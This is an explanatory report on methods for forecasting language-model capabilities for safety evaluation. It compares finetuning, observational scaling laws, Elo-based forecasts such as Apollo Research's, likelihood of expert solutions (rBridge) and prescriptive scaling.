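The gain from a single technique can exceed a fourfold margin. For example, Davidson and colleagues estimated that using a verifier to choose among 100 answers gave a compute-equivalent gain of more than 26 in maths. Regular retesting can catch such advances only if evaluators notice them. Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to study which advances should trigger a new test of a model already in use, and how to tell when those advances have happened.

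The gpt-oss study provided a different kind of margin by assuming an attacker with OpenAI's own training methods and a large budget. That assumption covers most people who might have misused the model in 2025, but not people who will still have the weights years later and use better methods.

### Does finetuning overstate the risk?

One objection to basing a release decision on a finetuned model is that few users could repeat the training. Most have neither the expertise nor a million dollars for computing, and those with both may have better options than an open-weight model. A developer could then withhold a useful model because it scored high after expert finetuning that nobody else is likely to do.

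This objection is strong for models that users can reach only through the developer's servers. The developer controls whether and how users can finetune the model, and can add safeguards or withdraw access if new risks appear. The score with realistic prompts and tools is therefore a better guide to present risk than the finetuned score, which still matters if someone might steal the weights.

The objection is much weaker for published weights. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't revoke access or add safeguards once people have downloaded the weights. If tests turn out to have been too cautious, a developer can still release the weights later, so withholding them by mistake is easier to correct than releasing them by mistake. One capable group could also finetune the model and share the result, so far more people may be able to use the finetuned version than could have trained it. Wallace and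 colleagues note that people have already published versions of many open models with the safety training removed.

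## How predictions from existing scores and expert solutions compare

Finetuning and repeated sampling take far less compute than training a new model, but fitting an emergence law still takes dozens of finetuning runs, and PassUntil can need many thousands of samples for one problem. That effort is worthwhile only if predictors that take less work do worse. An evaluator could instead use benchmark scores already published, or measure the probability a model assigns to a solution written by an expert.

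### Observational scaling laws

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used this pattern to predict scores without training any models. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. They applied principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated scores with a few weighted combinations that keep most of the differences between models. Three combinations accounted for about 97% of the variation, and one of them, a weighted average of all eight scores, accounted for nearly 80%.

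Within a model family, this general component rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but the slope varies between families. Tenfold more compute raised it by 0.52 for Llama 2 but by only 0.13 for OPT, an older family from Meta. Compute alone is therefore a poor guide for comparing models from different families.

To predict scores on a new task, Ruan and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to the three components S₁, S₂ and S₃:

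$$\text{score} = \sigma(\beta_1 S_1 + \beta_2 S_2 + \beta_3 S_3 + \alpha), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The weights β and the constant α come from models that have already taken the test. (The full version also allows for a minimum score above zero.)

Ruan and colleagues normally fitted the curve to models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the scores of stronger ones. The table gives typical prediction errors, in percentage points, on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. I converted these errors from the mean squared errors that Ruan and colleagues reported.

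| Task | Error using the components | Error using training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Word Unscramble | 6 | 11 |
| Persian QA | 6 | 14 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 11 | 25 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 10 | 35 |

"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" lowered the compute limit to a quarter of its usual value for the two arithmetic tasks, because otherwise too many of the models in the fit had nearly perfect scores. The paper published its curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. It reports that the predictions held up, which is better evidence than a good fit to models that already existed.

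There is much less evidence on agents. Ruan and colleagues held out the top 10% of models and predicted their overall scores on two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. The held-out models were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, with a typical error of 1.5 points, and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard, with an error of 6 points. Three results from 2023 models are weak evidence about how well such predictions would work on today's long agent tasks.

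The same approach can predict how much a technique will help stronger models. Ruan and colleagues fitted separate curves to GSM8K scores with and without chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. They did the same for self-consistency, which samples several chains of thought (five here) and submits the most common answer. Their curves imply these scores:

| Training compute of an equivalent Llama 2 model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | One sampled chain of thought | Self-consistency |
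|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 10^23 | 7% | 19% | 16% | 20% |
| 10^24 | 18% | 64% | 58% | 70% |

An evaluator who tried chain of thought only on the weakest models would see a gain of half a point and might dismiss the technique. Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves without any models near 10^24, and the curves predict a gain of 46 points there. Twelve well-chosen models were enough to reproduce the main trends, so a forecast of this kind can be made with very little testing.

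The curve works only with the target model's own scores on the standard benchmarks. Evaluators can use it to predict how an existing model will do as an agent before anyone builds the agent. For a model that doesn't exist yet, they first have to predict its components from the compute trend in its family or from something else, such as its release date.

### Apollo Research's forecasts for 2026

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, used release dates to forecast benchmark scores in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., February 2025). The researchers fitted a straight line to the best models' Elo ratings over time, then used an S-shaped curve to convert the predicted rating into a benchmark score. The ratings come from Chatbot Arena, where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer.

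They first tested six such methods on 38 existing models, fitting each method to older models and using it to predict newer ones. For frontier models, predicting through Elo gave a typical error of 9.5 points, compared with 12.5 for a curve fitted directly to release dates. Predicting through the general component of benchmark scores gave a slightly lower error of 8.2 points, but many frontier models lack some of those scores, while almost all have a public Elo rating.

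The forecasts covered real software issues (SWE-bench Verified), hacking competition tasks (Cybench) and machine learning research tasks (RE-Bench, where a score of 1 is the expert baseline). Low elicitation meant a simple agent with a few tools, and high elicitation meant the best agents on public leaderboards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with Apollo's simple agent and 62% with the best public one.

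| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast for January 2026 | High-elicitation forecast | Best result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | Faster progress than surveyed forecasters expected |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.13 |

The two numerical results come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which graded a separate survey of human forecasters. The Cybench comparison comes from AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* and doesn't show whether Apollo's own 66% was too low.

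On SWE-bench Verified, the high-elicitation forecast was about 6 points too high, within the typical error of the earlier tests. The survey's median forecast was almost the same, at 88%. The scenario AI 2027 predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best score by then was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

Flaws in the benchmark make the miss hard to interpret. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59% of those audited, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that failed all of these flawed problems and solved every other one would score about 84%, below Apollo's forecast. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, which could raise their scores.

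The low-elicitation forecasts were probably too low. FAR.AI, a research organisation, reports in *AI in 2025* that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 74% on SWE-bench late that year. That is 20 points above the forecast, but the comparison is fair only if the two models' agents were as simple as Apollo's.

On RE-Bench, the best result was far above 0.73 and very close to the survey's median forecast of 1.1. But the survey's rules, reproduced in Mantic's *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7 RE-Bench tasks*, allowed any scaffolding and other elicitation at inference time, so better agents may explain part of the gap between 0.73 and the actual result. Apollo had expected agents to reach a score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The actual date falls inside that interval, but this is weak evidence for the forecast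 because the interval spans nearly eight years.

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they left out the new reasoning models and the extra inference compute those models use. Forecasts that extrapolate from release dates rely on progress continuing at the old rate, and they can't predict when a new training method will change it.

### How probable a small model finds an expert's solution

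A model that can't solve a problem may still assign higher probability to the steps of a correct solution than a weaker model does. Scoring those steps takes one pass through the text, without sampling or finetuning.

Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, built a method called rBridge on this idea. A strong model, GPT-4o, writes out its reasoning for each benchmark problem. The small model then reads the reasoning, and rBridge averages its loss on each token:

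$$\text{rBridge} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,(-\log p_t)$$

Here T is the number of tokens, p_t is the probability the small model gives to token t, and w_t is GPT-4o's confidence in that token, rescaled to range from 0 to 1. The weights should make the essential steps count more than line breaks and phrasing, where a writer has many equally good options.

Koh and colleagues related the rBridge score of a 1-billion-parameter model to the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter model at the same stages of training. The average error across six benchmarks in maths, science, common sense and programming was 1.4 points. Most of the improvement came from the written reasoning. Removing the weights raised the error to only 1.5 points, while replacing the reasoning with the benchmarks' reference answers raised it to 5.2. Reference answers are often short or oddly formatted, and small models assign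 such text low probability for reasons unrelated to the task.

Koh and colleagues' test was easier than forecasting an unbuilt model, because they needed the large model's scores to fit the relation and most of the held-out checkpoints lay between ones used in the fit. A harder test used a relation fitted on one pretraining dataset to predict the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on another. The error was below 1.5 points on four benchmarks but almost 10 points on CommonsenseQA.

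Predictions reduced compute the most when they were used to choose pretraining data. Koh and colleagues used models with 4 to 98 million parameters to rank 25 datasets by how well a 1.2-billion-parameter model would do after training on each. The ranking ordered about 81% of dataset pairs correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. Their metric matched the ranking quality of the others with 100 to 733 times less compute, but the comparison covered only two benchmarks, ARC Challenge and CommonsenseQA.

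Patel and colleagues extended the idea by calculating 80 statistics from each reading of an expert solution, such as how often the expert's next token is among the model's top five choices. Unlike rBridge, their method doesn't need the expert's token probabilities, so the expert can be a person or a closed model. On the same 25 datasets, their best statistic ordered more than 85% of pairs correctly with about a hundred-thousandth of the large model's training compute. Ordinary benchmark accuracy needed roughly 10,000 times more compute to do as well. The result probably overstates how well the method works, because Patel and colleagues picked the best of 80 statistics.

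They also ranked 18 finished reasoning models on benchmarks left out when fitting the ranking. A weighted combination of the statistics had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the actual scores, compared with 0.33 for rBridge. A likelihood score that works well within one training run can evidently fail when comparing models from different developers. One plausible reason is that it also measures how closely a model's style resembles the expert's.

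To test forecasts over time, Patel and colleagues used the first 80,000 steps of one 7-billion-parameter model's training to predict its scores after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. The forecast based on expert solutions had an average error of 2.4 points across ten multiple-choice benchmarks, compared with 5.9 for a curve based on loss and 5.5 for one based on compute. However, it was the most accurate on only five of the ten. On OpenBookQA it was off by 6.9 points, while the compute curve was almost exactly right. Patel and colleagues did not test agent tasks or extrapolate to larger models.

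### What post-training can reach at a given compute

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of open models to estimate the best score developers can expect after finetuning and RL, given a pretraining budget. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the score that 98% of post-trained models do not exceed at each level of pretraining compute. With 10^24 operations, the estimated score is 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), and 54% on the hardest problems in MATH.

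The curves were tested by fitting them to one period's models and applying them to the next period's. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. An error of that size can still put up to 4% of models above the curve, twice the intended 2%. The average error across all six benchmarks was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a constant ceiling that ignored compute. The test covered only levels of compute that both periods shared, so it doesn't show how well the curves predict larger models.

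Maths scores rose too fast for a fixed curve to fit. In a related fit, the estimated attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model on the hard MATH problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15% to only 52%. Base models already scored close to the attainable level on MMLU-Pro but far below it on maths and instruction following. This can help developers decide where to try finetuning, since they can expect it to add little on a test of knowledge.

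### Against finetuning and sampling

For a direct comparison with finetuning, Koh and colleagues finetuned the 1-billion-parameter checkpoints, following Snell and colleagues, and used the resulting scores to predict the performance of the 13-billion-parameter model. The table gives the average error in percentage points on the four benchmarks that have data for finetuning.

| Benchmark | Small model's ordinary accuracy | Small model's accuracy after finetuning | rBridge |
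|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.2 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| MATH500 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 7.3 | 8.8 | 1.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 4.0 | 5.9 | 2.2 |
| Average | 4.4 | 5.1 | 1.4 |

Finetuning slightly improved the forecasts on the two maths benchmarks and made them worse on the other two. This result counts against using the finetuned score as a direct predictor, but it doesn't test the emergence law, because Koh and colleagues did not fit a curve to different amounts of finetuning data or try to predict when the large model would rise above chance.

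Neither they nor Patel and colleagues included repeated sampling, so we can't tell from their results whether likelihood predicts better than PassUntil. The closest evidence is the Pythia experiment by Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, in which the probability of written solutions predicted pass@k about as well as compute did. A fair comparison would use all three methods to predict the same larger model's performance on a programming benchmark with strict tests.

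The methods also differ in what they need and how far researchers have tested them.

| Method | Inputs and main cost | Range tested | If every present model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence law | Task examples; dozens of finetuning runs | About 4 times the compute | Works if finetuning lifts some models above chance |
| PassUntil | A strict checker; up to 100,000 samples per problem | About 2.5 times the compute | Works if sampling finds rare successes |
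| Observational scaling law | Standard scores for the target; tests of a dozen or more models | From Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 405B | Needs some models above chance |
| Release date and Elo | Public ratings; benchmark scores for existing models | About 11 months | Needs some scores above zero |
| Likelihood of expert solutions | Written solutions and token probabilities; one reading of each | About 18 times the steps in one training run | Can rank models, but needs successes to predict a score |
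| Prescriptive scaling | Scores for thousands of post-trained models | No extrapolation in compute | Gives no forecast of when success begins |

When some models already succeed at a task, published scores are the obvious place to start. Using them takes little compute, and the observational laws have passed a test on models released later. For predicting the effect of RL, pretraining loss is also a low-compute alternative to pass@k. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that it strongly predicts scores after a given amount of RL.

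When every model scores zero, the scores don't determine the position of an S-shaped curve fitted to them. Finetuning and sampling can still find differences between the models. Measuring the likelihood each model assigns to a correct solution can too, with much less compute, but a steadily improving likelihood doesn't show when the model will start producing correct answers by itself. The evaluator also needs a written solution, which may not be the one the model would give.
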